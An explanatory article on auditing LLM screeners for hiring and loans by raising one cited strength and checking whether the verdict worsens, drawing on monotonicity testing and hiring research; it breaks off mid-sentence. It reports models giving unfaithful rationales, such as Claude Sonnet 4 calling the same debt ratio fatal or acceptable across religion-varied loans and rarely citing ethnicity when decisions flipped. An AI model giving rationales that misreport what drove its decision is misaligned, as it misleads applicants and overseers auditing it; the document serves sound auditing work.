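# Testing a language model's stated reasons by improving one strength in a job or loan application

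## What it means to raise one strength and watch the verdict

Employers and lenders use large language models, programs that generate text in reply to text, to read applications and recommend what to do with them. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) repeats an estimate, marked as alleged, that roughly 90% of employers filter or rank candidates with some kind of AI tool. A *screener* is a language model together with the prompt and output format that an organisation uses with it.

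The screener's *verdict* on an application may be accept or reject, a score, a rank, or a choice between applicants. A score can show differences that an accept-or-reject verdict does not. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) ran four models on 210 synthetic résumés and varied the output format. For a backend engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave one résumé an average score of 72.0 out of 100. The average fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications, and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones. When the model could answer only "shortlist" or "reject", it shortlisted all three versions every time.

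Many screeners also return a *rationale*, a written explanation of the verdict. A *cited strength* is any feature described in the rationale as favouring the applicant. The examples throughout use two invented applicants.

- **The analyst** wants a post as a data analyst. The screener gives her 74 out of 100 against a cut-off of 70, so she goes through. The rationale cites her 3.4 grade average (on the US four-point scale), her four years' experience and a warm reference from her manager.
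- **The borrower** wants a $15,000 loan. His screener returns only accept or reject, and it accepts him. The rationale cites his $58,000 income and his six years in one job.

Whether the cited strengths really helped is a question of the rationale's *faithfulness*. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the factors underlying the decision. It calls an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the decision, and unsound if it cites one that didn't. The analyst's rationale is incomplete if her home address moved her score but the rationale left it out, and unsound if it cited her reference but the reference made no difference. Neither label fits well if the rationale says her grade average helped when it lowered her score, because the rationale then has the right factor but the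 wrong direction. Raising one strength and watching the verdict is a way to look for this kind of error.

Opinions differ on how much to trust such rationales in general. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model's explanations of itself are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports an experiment in which other models predicted a model's behaviour with and without its explanations. The explanations improved predictions for every model studied, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. These findings are compatible, because explanations can carry useful information across many cases and still be wrong in the one an analyst is examining. So it makes sense to test particular rationales rather than trust or distrust them all.

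### Why comparing two applicants settles little

The obvious check is to compare the analyst with other applicants. Suppose another candidate for the post has a 3.8 grade average and scores 66, eight points below the analyst, whose 3.4 average the rationale cited as a strength. Does this mean the rationale misreported what counted toward the score?

The other candidate's lower score, despite better grades, doesn't necessarily show that the rationale was false. The employer can point out that this candidate has only two years' experience. Suppose the screener in effect adds 10 points per grade point and 6 points per year of work. Compared with the first applicant, the other candidate gains 4 points for grades (0.4 × 10) and loses 12 for experience (2 × 6), which gives 66. In that case, grades helped both applicants and the rationale was accurate.

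Nobody outside the organisation knows the screener's real weights, and often nobody inside does either. Roy and colleagues had to estimate them by fitting a regression to the scores, and found that different required qualifications had different effects in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model. Unequal weights are therefore common, which gives an employer a lot of freedom to explain a ranking. If the lower-scoring candidate is weaker on at least one qualification, some set of positive weights will reproduce the ranking.

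*Holistic weighing*, which means judging an application as a whole with no fixed weight for each factor, leaves even more room for excuses. A good grade may count for a lot in one application and for little in another. This is a respectable way to judge people, but "other factors outweighed it" can then explain away any strength in any application that did badly.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how flexible a model's excuse can be. The researchers sent seven models pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one attribute. In one pair, two copies of a loan application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one copy, and its reasoning treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem. It approved the other, reasoning that good creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

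Another pair concerned a janitor with a stated income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model described the income in its reasoning as implausible for a janitor and a possible sign of fraud, and rejected him. When the application described him as African American, the model listed the same income as a strength and approved the loan.

One pair like this proves little, because the researchers collected a single response per version and a model can change its decision by chance. The pattern over many pairs is stronger evidence. Across 1,490 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved the minority-ethnicity version 6.0 percentage points more often, but it cited ethnicity in its reasoning in under 2% of the pairs where the decision flipped. A model can therefore say it weighed the same facts and reach either verdict. A reader who sees only "outweighed by other factors"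 can't tell whether the model weighed those factors or produced a justification to fit its verdict.

### Comparing an applicant with an improved copy

We can now compare the analyst with herself by changing her grade average from 3.4 to 3.7, leaving every other word of the application alone, and sending it again. This is an *improving edit*, which raises one cited strength and should leave everything else as it was. Suppose the score comes back as 71.

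Her four years' experience and her reference are the same in both copies, so neither can have outweighed the better grade. Anything in the file that counted against her was already included in the first score of 74. In the earlier arithmetic, the experience term stays the same and the grade term rises by 3 points (0.3 × 10), which brings the score to 77. A smaller positive weight on grades would give a smaller rise, and a weight of zero would give no change. In this kind of sum, only a negative weight on grades would lower the score, and that would contradict a rationale that listed the grade as a strength.

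That is the basic reply to the holistic-weighing excuse. It also applies to screeners with no fixed weights, as long as a better grade does not change how the screener reads the rest of the file, but there are real doubts about that condition. A *wrong-way change* is a worse verdict after an edit that improves the application.

The test edits a feature that the model cited as a merit in its rationale. Arcuschin and colleagues mostly edited details that should not matter, such as names and pronouns, and looked for any difference in the verdict. In this test, a difference is acceptable as long as the verdict becomes more favorable.

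### Dominance and monotonicity

Two definitions make the reasoning exact. One application *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every relevant respect and better in at least one. *Monotonicity* is the property that raising one strength, all else equal, never makes the verdict worse. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, write it in one line:

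$$f(x, z+\delta) \ge f(x, z) \quad \text{for every } \delta > 0 \text{ and every } x, z$$

Here *f* is the score, *z* is the strength being improved (such as the grade average), *δ* is the size of the improvement, and *x* is the rest of the application, which stays fixed. Dominance is a relation between two applications, while monotonicity is a property of the screener. The improved copy dominates the original by construction, so a monotonic screener scores it at least as high.

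The analyst's original application has a 3.4 average, four years' experience and a score of 74. We can compare it with other applications that include an equally warm reference and match hers in every other relevant respect.

| Application set beside the original | Does it dominate? | If it scores 78 | If it scores 71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved copy: 3.7 average, four years | Yes | Monotonicity met | Monotonicity broken |
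| Another applicant: 3.6 average, five years | Yes | Ranking respects dominance | Ranking violates dominance |
| Another applicant: 3.8 average, two years | No | Nothing follows | Nothing follows |

With real people, the comparison in the middle row is rarely as good as the one in the top row. Two applicants differ in dozens of ways, including how well they write and where they have worked, and someone has to confirm that the second is at least as good in all of them. If the second application is instead an edited copy of the first, they only have to check the edit.

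A score of 71 still clears the cut-off of 70, so an accept-or-reject verdict would not show that the score had fallen. A fall to 68 would show in both the score and the verdict. For the borrower, whose screener gives no score, monotonicity means that an accepted application must stay accepted when his income rises from $58,000 to $64,000. If the screener had rejected him at $58,000, the verdict could not get worse, so the test could not detect a violation.

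Monotonicity also allows ties, so an improved copy that scores 74 again doesn't break the rule. Castleman and colleagues use a stricter standard for their résumé pairs. They expect a candidate with all of another's relevant qualifications and at least one more to win outright, and they count a tie as an error. That suits their question of whether a screener can pick out the better candidate. In a test of the rationale, a tie is ambiguous, because the model may have reported the strength faithfully but given it too little weight to change the verdict.

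Whether a good screener should be monotone depends on the feature and its range, so the tester has to justify the rule each time. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) includes the rule among the intuitions people sensibly apply to loans, then gives a counterexample. More income usually makes repayment more likely, but an exceptionally high income can come with volatile self-employment and irregular cash flow, which may legitimately lower the estimate. The borrower's $64,000 is far below that level.

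Where the rule holds, a violation reveals an error even if nobody knows the right verdict. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) explains that if two answers cannot both be right, at least one is wrong, although the check does not show which. If the original application scores 74 and the improved copy scores 71, the 74 might be too high or the 71 too low.

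### Where the test comes from

The idea is older than language models. Software engineers often cannot look up a program's correct output, so they use *metamorphic testing*, which checks a relation between several runs. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 37 degrees can still tell that a sine program has a bug if it returns different values for 37 and 143 degrees, because the two sines are equal. Castleman and colleagues describe their résumé pairs as metamorphic testing and credit the method to T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu.

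*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to language software under the name CheckList. In an *invariance test*, the tester makes a change that should not matter and checks that the output stays the same. In a *directional expectation test*, the tester makes a change that should push the output one way, and the model fails if the output goes the other way. For instance, the researchers added phrases such as "You are lame." to tweets about airlines and checked that the measured sentiment did not become more positive, which they could do without labeling any tweets. In 34.6% of cases, the sentiment score from Google's commercial service rose by more than 0.1.

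Wang and Gupta trained a small neural network on 19,064 law students' records to predict who would pass the bar exam from two inputs, undergraduate grades and the LSAT admission test. At an LSAT score of 15, the network rated a student with a 2.7 grade average as more likely to pass than one with a 3.5. They suggest that the model had overfitted in regions with few students, and to fix this they built monotonicity into the model during training.

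That remedy doesn't help an outsider who can only send inputs and read outputs. In *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, Sharma and Wehrheim (2020) present what they describe as the first automatic monotonicity test for such "black-box" models. Their running example is a loan classifier trained on five past customers, among whom longer employment contracts never went with smaller loans. Yet the classifier offers a customer with an income of $30,000 a "high" loan when the contract length is 9 and only a "medium" loan when it is 10. None of the five customers combined a contract under 10 with an income of $30,000 or more, so the classifier was extrapolating in that region.

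To find such pairs, Sharma and Wehrheim's method trains a decision tree to imitate the black-box model. It then uses a logic solver to compute a pair of inputs on which the tree breaks monotonicity, and tests that pair on the model itself. If the model doesn't break monotonicity on that pair, the method adds the model's answers to the training data for a better tree.

They also distinguish weak from strong monotonicity. Under *weak* monotonicity, the verdict must improve or stay the same when one feature rises and all others stay fixed. *Strong* monotonicity requires this even if the other features change. Objecting that a candidate with a 3.8 average scored below the analyst demands strong monotonicity in grades, which hardly any sensible screener would satisfy. The improved copy tests only weak monotonicity.

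Fluri and colleagues later asked the language model GPT-3.5-turbo for bail decisions and found that adding crimes to a suspect's record sometimes made bail more likely. Roy and colleagues apply the same rule to hiring, where adding relevant evidence should not worsen an evaluation and removing it should not improve one. Researchers have since counted how often screeners break such rules.

In all of these tests, the tester sets the expectation by deciding that experience is good or that crimes are bad, whereas the test of a rationale takes its expectation from the model's own output. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran a very similar test in reverse, using answer options in a quiz instead of job applicants. When a model's stated reason for ruling out an option was that its profile lacked a certain fact, such as a director's date of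 death, Rastogi inserted a sentence supplying the fact and asked again. In one of three experimental designs, this moved the choice towards the rejected option significantly more than an irrelevant sentence of about the same length did. In the other two, the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reason caused the original decision. The same difficulty is likely with job or loan applications, and most of the steps below are meant to reduce it.

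### The steps of the test

1. **Choose the strength.** Pick one cited strength for which more is clearly better over the range in question. The analyst's grade average qualifies between 3.4 and 3.7.
2. **Write the improving edit.** Raise that strength and change nothing else. A higher grade average must not bring along a new honours award or contradict a transcript elsewhere in the file.
3. **Write a control edit.** Make a matching change in length, place or style that adds no relevant strength. If the control also lowers the score, the fall may have nothing to do with grades.
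4. **Re-run the original.** Language models can return different outputs for identical inputs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* stresses, so a drop from 74 to 71 means little if the unchanged application also scores 71 now and then.
5. **Query the screener.** Send the original, the improved copy and the control many times each, with the same model, prompt and output format.
6. **Count the wrong-way changes.** Compare their frequency after the improving edit with the frequency after the control edit and in the re-runs.
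7. **Interpret the result.** Decide what an excess of wrong-way changes implies about the rationale, which said that the grade average counted in the analyst's favour.

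## Choosing a strength for which more is better

If an applicant's score drops after a strength is improved, the drop is suspicious only if no sensible decision-maker would count the improvement against her. For example, if the tester changes the analyst's experience from four years to twenty, a recruiter filling a fairly junior post could reasonably wonder why she wants it and how long she would stay. The rationale may still be accurate if her score falls, since four years' experience can count in her favour even when twenty would raise doubts.

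Before running the test, the tester has to establish, from sources other than the screener, that lowering the score for extra years would be unreasonable. Controls and repeated queries can show only that the extra years lowered the score.

### Settling the direction before the first query

The obvious place to start is the employer's or lender's written criteria. Job adverts usually list required and preferred qualifications, and Castleman and colleagues used those two lists to decide which of two résumés was better. Preferred qualifications are especially helpful because they show that the employer wants more than the minimum. Suppose the employer wants an analyst with three to six years' experience and would prefer a strong academic record. Increasing an applicant's experience from four years to five keeps it within the range, and a 3.7 grade average fits the preference better than a 3.4.

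For a loan, the equivalent documents are the lender's rules. If the lender limits repayments to a certain share of income, raising the borrower's income from $58,000 to $64,000 can only help him under that rule.

Written rules leave gaps, so the tester should also ask people who make these decisions. Roy and colleagues had fifteen domain experts check their job criteria and the intended order of their résumé pairs. The tester should show each expert both copies of the application and ask for any fair reason to score the improved one lower for this post. Asking "Is a higher grade better?" is less useful, because experts will tend to think of the typical applicant and almost all of them will say yes. One good reason is enough to make the improvement smaller or pick another strength, even if nine other experts see no problem. The experts should answer before they see the screener's verdict,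 which could influence them.

The tester then writes down the expected direction and dates it. An entry for the analyst might read: "Raising the grade average from 3.4 to 3.7 in an application for the data analyst post should raise the score or leave it the same. This holds for averages from 3.0 to 4.0. Three recruiters saw no fair reason for a lower score." If the tester plans to try several strengths, each one gets an entry. Otherwise the tester could try ten, report only the one that lowered the score, and explain afterwards why the expected direction was obvious. An employer could just as easily come up with a reason for the lower score after seeing it.

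### Why employers turn down overqualified applicants

Extra experience and education are the improvements most likely to draw a fair objection. Oliver Hahl, Roman Galperin and two colleagues studied this objection with people who had hiring experience. HRM Online reports that participants judged mock LinkedIn pages for an extremely capable candidate, a moderately capable one, or both. Wiker (2019), in *Study Shows Hiring Managers View Overqualified Job Seekers as Lacking Commitment*, reports that managers tended to see the overqualified candidates as less committed to the job and the company, and might pass them over for someone with less experience.

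In an interview with Delve, a podcast from McGill University, Galperin said hiring managers had told the researchers that an overqualified candidate might leave soon, or might stay but lack motivation and be hard to manage. He also described roughly how much experience is too much. Having what the employer asked for, or slightly more, is fine, he said, but having twenty years when the employer asked for five is a problem. So is having a PhD for a job that needs an undergraduate degree.

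The worry has some basis. NBER's *Job Mismatch and Early Career Outcomes* (2025) summarises a study of recruits to the US Air Force, which assigns people to more than 130 jobs partly on test scores. Julie Berry Cullen, Gordon Dahl and Richard De Thorpe compared each recruit's score with the average in the same job. To separate the effect of mismatch from that of ability, they used chance variation in which jobs were open and who else was joining. An extra 10 percentage points of surplus ability raised the share of recruits who left within three years by 4.9 points, from a baseline of 14%. It also improved scores on job-specific tests and raised the chance of promotion by 4.5 points, from a baseline of 18%. An employer could therefore have a decent reason to mark down excess ability if it cares more about keeping staff than about their skill.

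Real employers don't always object to extra qualifications, though. For *Do Employers Prefer Overqualified Graduates?*, Verhaest, Bogaert and colleagues sent two invented applications to each of 512 Belgian vacancies for starter jobs that required a bachelor's degree. Both applicants were young men, one with a bachelor's degree and the other with a master's as well. The master's graduates got interview invitations from 20.5% of employers and the bachelor's graduates from 17.2%. Among vacancies explicitly open to both degrees, master's graduates were 70.6% more likely to get an invitation. Among the rest, the researchers found no difference in positive reactions.

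These results are consistent if it matters how far an applicant exceeds the minimum. A master's degree is one step above the minimum for a first job, whereas Galperin's examples are several steps above it. Verhaest and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in nine European countries, in which recruiters chose among graduates for a junior post. On average, the recruiters treated bachelor's and master's graduates alike but were less likely to choose someone with a PhD.

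The applicant's sex can also change the direction of the effect. In *He's Overqualified, She's Highly Committed*, Elizabeth Campbell and Hahl report two studies in which managers saw overqualified men as less committed to the firm than sufficiently qualified men, and were less likely to hire them. Overqualified women did not face this penalty. Managers took their extra qualifications as evidence of commitment to a career, which they otherwise tended to doubt in women.

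A penalty that depends on the applicant's sex is not a fair reason for a lower verdict, even if human managers impose it, so the tester can't just copy what employers do. Studies of employers are still useful because they show which objections people raise, and the tester can then judge whether each objection is reasonable for the job.

### How Gemini 2.0 Flash scored freelancers

Language models may weigh the same features differently from people. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) measured this for one model in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*. The researchers work at Malt, an online marketplace where companies hire freelancers. They asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model already used on the platform, how likely a client was to hire a given software developer for a given project.

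They used a *full factorial design*, which means building every combination of the chosen values. Freelancers had one, five or nine years' experience and charged one of five daily rates between €300 and €500. They also varied skills, reputation on the platform, education, work history, working arrangements and first name, which gave 10,800 profiles. Each of the 16 project briefs, in which clients describe the work, offered €400 a day and required at least five years' experience.

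Matching every profile with every brief produced 172,800 pairs. Each experience level appeared equally often with every combination of the other values, so a difference in average score between five-year and nine-year profiles comes from the difference in experience.

For each pair, the model gave a score from 0 to 10 and a justification of at most two sentences. The researchers queried each pair three times and averaged the scores, though repeats differed in only 2.48% of pairs and never by more than a point. They then used a regression to estimate each feature's effect on the score, relative to a strong reference profile that matched the brief in every respect.

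| Difference from the reference profile | Effect on the score, in points |
|---|---|
| Experience below the five-year minimum | −2.25 |
| Experience above the minimum | +0.07 |
| No track record on the platform | −1.2 |
| One completed project on the platform | −0.56 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.7 |
| Daily rate above or below €400 | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |

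Four more years of experience added 2.25 points when they brought a freelancer up to the minimum, but only 0.07 on average when they took a freelancer beyond it. This complicates the test, because a rationale will mostly cite strengths that already meet the requirement, where more experience made little difference.

A small average gain can also hide losses. If scores move a point at a time, a gain of 0.07 could mean that the score rose in 7 pairs out of 100 and fell in none, or that it rose in 17 and fell in 10. Hoffmann and colleagues report averages, which don't distinguish these cases. When the expected gain is this close to zero, chance variation alone can produce a fair number of drops.

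It therefore helps to choose a strength that can still raise the score when it improves. Reputation was one such strength in this experiment. A single completed project might well be cited as a freelancer's strength, but a freelancer with only one scored 0.56 points below the reference profile, which had a high reputation.

The researchers tested at most nine years of experience, so they did not test anything like Galperin's twenty years against five. The projects also lasted six months, which gave clients less reason to fear that an overqualified person would leave. For a permanent job, the small reward for experience above the minimum could become a penalty.

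Gemini gave lower scores to freelancers whose daily rate was either above or below €400, so neither a higher nor a lower rate could be assumed to be a strength. This was so even though a client might be expected to prefer a cheaper freelancer, other things being equal. One of Gemini's justifications was that the "rate is below the offer, which may indicate limited experience". But the profiles stated each freelancer's experience, and the cheaper profiles had the same mix of experience as those at €400. The low rate therefore reduced their scores in addition to any effect of years of experience.

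Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a low rate may be a sign of lower competence, but may also come from a pricing strategy or an urgent need for money. A lower rate saves the client money but can also suggest lower quality, so it can make an application either more or less attractive. If a rationale listed a freelancer's competitive rate as a strength, and the score fell when the tester lowered the rate further, that would not show that the stated reason was false. Writing down the expected direction before the test protects the tester here, because "cheaper is better" and "cheap looks inexperienced" both sound obvious once the score is in.

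The output format can also change how much weight the model gives each feature. When the researchers asked the model to rank three profiles instead of scoring them one at a time, skills became by far the most influential feature, while experience and reputation lost weight. An edit that has a large effect on a score may therefore have only a small effect on a rank.

### Raising a value and adding an item

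A tester can try to improve the analyst's application by raising her grade average or by adding a short online certificate. The certificate is less certain to make the application stronger.

People who judge a collection of good things tend to average them instead of adding them up. *The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) showed that adding a mildly good item can therefore make people judge an otherwise very good package less favourably. People who prepare such packages don't expect this, and across seven studies they included everything favourable they had. In one study, they chose to spend more to make a product bundle look costlier, and evaluators valued it less.

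The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a judge gives the analyst 8 out of 10 for her grades, 7 for her experience and 9 for her reference, an average of 8. If the better grade average earns 8.6, the overall average rises to 8.2. If the tester instead adds a certificate worth 5, the average falls to 7.25, although there is nothing wrong with the certificate. In general, for *n* items with an average of *m*:

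$$\text{raising one item by } \delta:\ +\frac{\delta}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{adding an item worth } t:\ \frac{t-m}{n+1}$$

If a judge averages the marks for an applicant's strengths, improving an existing strength always raises the average, but adding a new one lowers it whenever the new strength is weaker than the average of those already there. A judge who adds the marks up would reward both edits, so improving an existing strength is the safe choice whichever way the judge works.

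Experts show the effect too. Weaver and Garcia (2018), in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, asked law professors to assess candidates for law faculty posts. Adding publications in middle-tier journals to one in a higher-tier journal lowered a candidate's rating when the professors judged that candidate alone, but raised it when they judged two candidates side by side. If language models behave similarly, a screener that scores one application at a time is more likely to penalise an added item than a screener that compares two applications.

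There is little evidence on whether language models add up an applicant's strengths or average them. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a weighted sum of the features explained 90% of the variation in Gemini's scores. This result is consistent with either adding or averaging, because their profiles all had essentially the same sections, and with a fixed number of items a sum and an average put the profiles in the same order.

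An added item can also count against the applicant. In *The Impact of Higher Education on Employer Perceptions*, a résumé experiment from 2025, a completed master's degree made candidates more desirable, but human resource managers rated an incomplete one below a bachelor's degree alone. Part of a master's course presumably teaches something, but dropping out may suggest a lack of persistence. Work experience can have a similar effect. *Unemployment or overeducation* describes a field experiment in which employers with permanent jobs to fill held it against a candidate that he had spent a year in a job below his level of education.

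Even if every judge summed the marks, adding the certificate would still leave the analyst's grades, experience and reference unchanged. If her score fell, the tester would learn something about certificates, but not whether the cited strengths counted in her favour.

### Six common strengths

Grades are among the easiest strengths to use. The scale has a fixed top, and it is hard to think of a fair reason to prefer a 3.4 average to a 3.7 from the same degree. The benefit probably levels off once an applicant meets the employer's standard. But human recruiters don't reward good grades equally in men and women. Vice reported a study by Quadlin in which high-achieving men who had majored in mathematics were three times as likely to get a call back as high-achieving women. The study compared men with women, so it doesn't show that better grades lowered a woman's own chances, and such a penalty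 would be unfair anyway.

More *experience* is clearly better up to the stated minimum and usually a little beyond it. The benefit can then level off, as it did with Gemini, and far above the advertised range, more experience may count against the applicant. The type of experience matters too, so the analyst's fifth year should be in the same kind of job and at the same level as the other four. Extra years can also imply other changes, such as a higher age, and the wording of the edit has to account for them.

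A *reference* has no number to raise, so the tester has to make it warmer. The safest way is to have the same manager praise more strongly a quality that the job needs. If the letter is already full of superlatives, there may be no room for improvement, and adding a second, lukewarm letter could lower the average impression. Too much praise can also backfire. If the manager writes that the analyst could run the whole department, the reader may worry more that she will soon leave. Hahl's advice to overqualified applicants suggests that the manager should instead vouch for her interest in the job. Wiker quotes him as saying that this kind of support helps to overcome doubts about commitment.

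In a loan application, a higher *income* is better throughout the ordinary range, though the benefit shrinks once repayments take up only a small share of it. Very high incomes are an exception because they can be irregular. The new figure also has to be believable for the applicant's occupation, or it may suggest fraud, as the janitor's income did in one version of his application. In a job application, past pay is a poor choice because it raises the same questions about cost and quality as a freelancer's daily rate.

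*Job tenure* means different things to a lender and an employer. To a lender, eight years in one job instead of six suggests an income at least as steady, although most of the reassurance probably comes from the first few years. An employer might see a long stay in one role as loyalty or as a lack of progress, so the tester can't assume that longer tenure helps or hurts unless the employer has said which.

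*Credit history* offers some of the clearest directions for improvement, provided the tester changes the blemishes. In *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, Chen and Ye (2023) start from the rule that the estimated probability of default should rise with the number of late payments. They add that a payment more than 90 days late should count for more than one 30 to 59 days late. Removing a late payment or shortening the delay is therefore an improvement. Making a late payment older can also safely be treated as an improvement if it is the only one. If there are several, the comparison is less certain, because each additional late payment tends to matter less than the one before.

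The same shrinking effect matters when deciding how large an edit to make. In a credit model that Chen and Ye trained to respect these rules, the first payment 30 to 59 days late added 1.7 to an applicant's risk score and the second added 0.6. So clearing an applicant's only late payment should have a bigger effect than clearing one of several. Edits that improve one part of a record but worsen another are riskier. It isn't obvious whether replacing two short delays with one long one helps the applicant, and deleting a whole loan to remove its late payment also deletes the evidence that the applicant repaid it.

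### Sorting the edits

In this table, an edit is safe if it strengthens the application in the examples as described. Before using a conditional edit, the tester needs evidence that it does so from the advert, the lending rules or an expert.

| Edit | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grade average from 3.4 to 3.7, same degree | Safe | Raises an existing value and fits the employer's stated preference |
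| Borrower's income from $58,000 to $64,000 | Safe | Makes repayments a smaller share of an ordinary income |
| Removing a loan applicant's only late payment | Safe | Fewer late payments should never raise the estimated risk |
| Experience from four years to five | Conditional | Fine inside the advertised range, but the expected gain may be tiny |
| Warmer reference from the same manager | Conditional | Must praise a quality the job needs without suggesting that she has outgrown it |
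| Job tenure from six years to eight | Conditional | Favourable for a loan, ambiguous for a job |
| Master's degree instead of a bachelor's | Conditional | Helped in Belgium where employers explicitly welcomed both degrees |
| Experience from four years to twenty | Unsafe | Gives a fair reason to doubt that the applicant will stay |
| Lower daily rate or salary request | Unsafe | Saves money but may suggest lower quality |
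| Added certificate or second, lukewarm reference | Unsafe | May lower an average, and leaves the cited strengths unchanged |

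## Writing the improved application

The tester can raise the analyst's grade average from 3.4 to 3.7 by changing one digit. Other strengths are harder to improve. A warmer reference has to sound like her manager wrote it, and an extra year of work has to be consistent with the other dates in the file.

### Three ways to make the edit

A tester can swap a number or word, add a line, or rewrite a passage. The analyst's reference allows all three.

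| Edit | Text of the reference |
|---|---|
| Original | She is a good analyst and I can rely on her figures. I recommend her warmly. |
| Swapping a word | She is an outstanding analyst and I can rely on her figures. I recommend her warmly. |
| Adding a line | She is a good analyst and I can rely on her figures. She is the most careful person in my team. I recommend her warmly. |
| Rewriting | I have managed a dozen analysts, and none took more care over figures than she does. I would hire her again, and I recommend her warmly. |

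A swap barely changes the length or layout, and anyone can check it at a glance. It is the best choice when the strength appears as a number or as a word with a stronger alternative.

Adding a line works where there is nothing to swap, and it leaves the original wording intact. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, made 620 résumés this way to study what models infer about applicants' backgrounds. They varied only the "Additional Information" section and kept all the text before it identical to the byte, which a program can confirm. However, an extra line makes the file longer, and length alone can affect the verdict. A line that adds a new merit also has the same problem as the added certificate.

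A rewrite can sound the most natural, and it suits strengths that run through several sentences, such as leadership in a cover letter. But the rewrite in the table also adds that the manager has supervised a dozen analysts, which makes the praise more credible. If the score changed, the tester couldn't tell which part of the new wording caused it. Rewrites are therefore a last resort, and they depend heavily on a good control edit.

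### Before and after

| Strength | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Grade | BSc Statistics, 2018–2022. Grade average 3.4 | BSc Statistics, 2018–2022. Grade average 3.7 |
| Experience | BSc Statistics, 2018–2022. Data analyst, June 2022 to June 2026 | BSc Statistics, 2017–2021. Data analyst, June 2021 to June 2026 |
| Reference | She is a good analyst | She is an outstanding analyst |
| Income | Warehouse supervisor, $58,000 a year. Debt payments $1,450 a month (30% of income) | Warehouse supervisor, $64,000 a year. Debt payments $1,450 a month (27% of income) |
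| Job tenure | With current employer since June 2020 | With current employer since June 2018 |

To add a year of experience, the tester moves both the analyst's start date and her graduation a year earlier. Changing only the start date would have her working full-time a year before she graduated. The extra year could instead fill a gap in her work history, but closing a gap is a second improvement. It could also replace a year in another job, but that would remove whatever that job was worth. Moving the degree makes her about 27 instead of 26, which seems the least harmful option for this post.

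Job tenure raises the same difficulty. If the application lists an earlier job that ended in 2020, that job now has to end in 2018, so the borrower either spent two fewer years in it or started it earlier. An application that lists only the current job is easier to use.

### Facts that an edit implies

An edit that contradicts nothing in the application can still change what a reader believes about the applicant beyond the improved strength. Twenty years of experience suggests that she is in her forties, even if the file gives no age. An income of $120,000 suggests that a borrower listed as a warehouse supervisor actually has a different job.

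Language models draw inferences of this kind. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, aged 54 and 26. The question described their personal qualities but not their work history. In one explanation, the model suggested that the older applicant might have an advantage because she probably had more work experience. A screener could just as easily infer age from experience.

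Survey researchers have had this problem with human readers. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call two versions of a scenario *information equivalent* if readers form the same beliefs about its background from both. They described a country developing nuclear weapons to 3,080 Americans, telling some that it was a democracy and others that it was not. Average beliefs differed between the groups on all ten background features the researchers asked about, such as the country's region, wealth and religion. People who read "democracy" were more likely to imagine a rich, mostly Christian ally of the United States, so any of those beliefs might have affected their support for attacking it.

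Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found the same thing in GPT-4o mini, and their result looks much like a wrong-way change. They asked the model to play a shopper and varied the prices of 40 grocery products from zero to twice the usual price. When they raised only the current price, the model also assumed that the shopper had paid more last time, that a rival product cost more, and that the item was further from its expiry date.

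The researchers then asked whether the shopper would buy. Among about 1,000 real people, purchases fell as the price rose, but the model's purchases rose at first and then fell. A likely reason is that a low price suggested a worse product, such as one with an early expiry date. Someone who looked only at the model's decisions might have concluded that it treated a low price itself as a drawback.

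More capable models may be more prone to this. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had models play a character of a given age and sex, then varied what happened in the conversation. In newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash, this changed traits that were supposed to stay fixed, such as the character's race or political party. In an experiment about films, the two smallest and oldest models showed very little change. The researchers had expected those two to be the weakest at filling in missing context.

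### Which implied facts matter

Trying to prevent every inference would be a mistake, because an employer values a 3.7 average largely as a sign of ability and diligence, which the application may not mention. Dafoe and colleagues got the most balanced beliefs by building chance into a story in which an officer shot at the president of a fragile democracy, and the country became a dictatorship only if the president died. But if the analyst's application said her grades came from a lottery, nobody would have a reason to reward them.

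So the test requires only partial information equivalence. The edit may imply other good things that normally make the strength valuable, but nothing a fair reader could hold against the applicant.

Stating the fact in question can prevent some bad inferences, for instance by putting the analyst's age in both copies. Dafoe and colleagues found that extra details corrected beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not other beliefs. The added details can also become too prominent. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a rival drink, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the rival. Lin and colleagues found that general details such as region and income at first increased the unwanted changes in several models, while details closely tied to the subject of the experiment usually reduced them.

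A tester should therefore add a fact only if the edit clearly puts it in doubt, and should add it to both copies. This changes the original, so the tester needs to get a new verdict and rationale for it from the model.

Gui and Toubia's preferred solution was to tell the model that the price had been set at random. This made predictions more accurate for every model they tried. The solution doesn't suit a test of a screener, because the extra sentence would change the prompt that the employer uses.

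The tester can also check for implied facts directly. Lin and colleagues asked about traits that should have stayed the same, in a separate branch of the conversation for each question, and compared the answers using the *total variation distance*:

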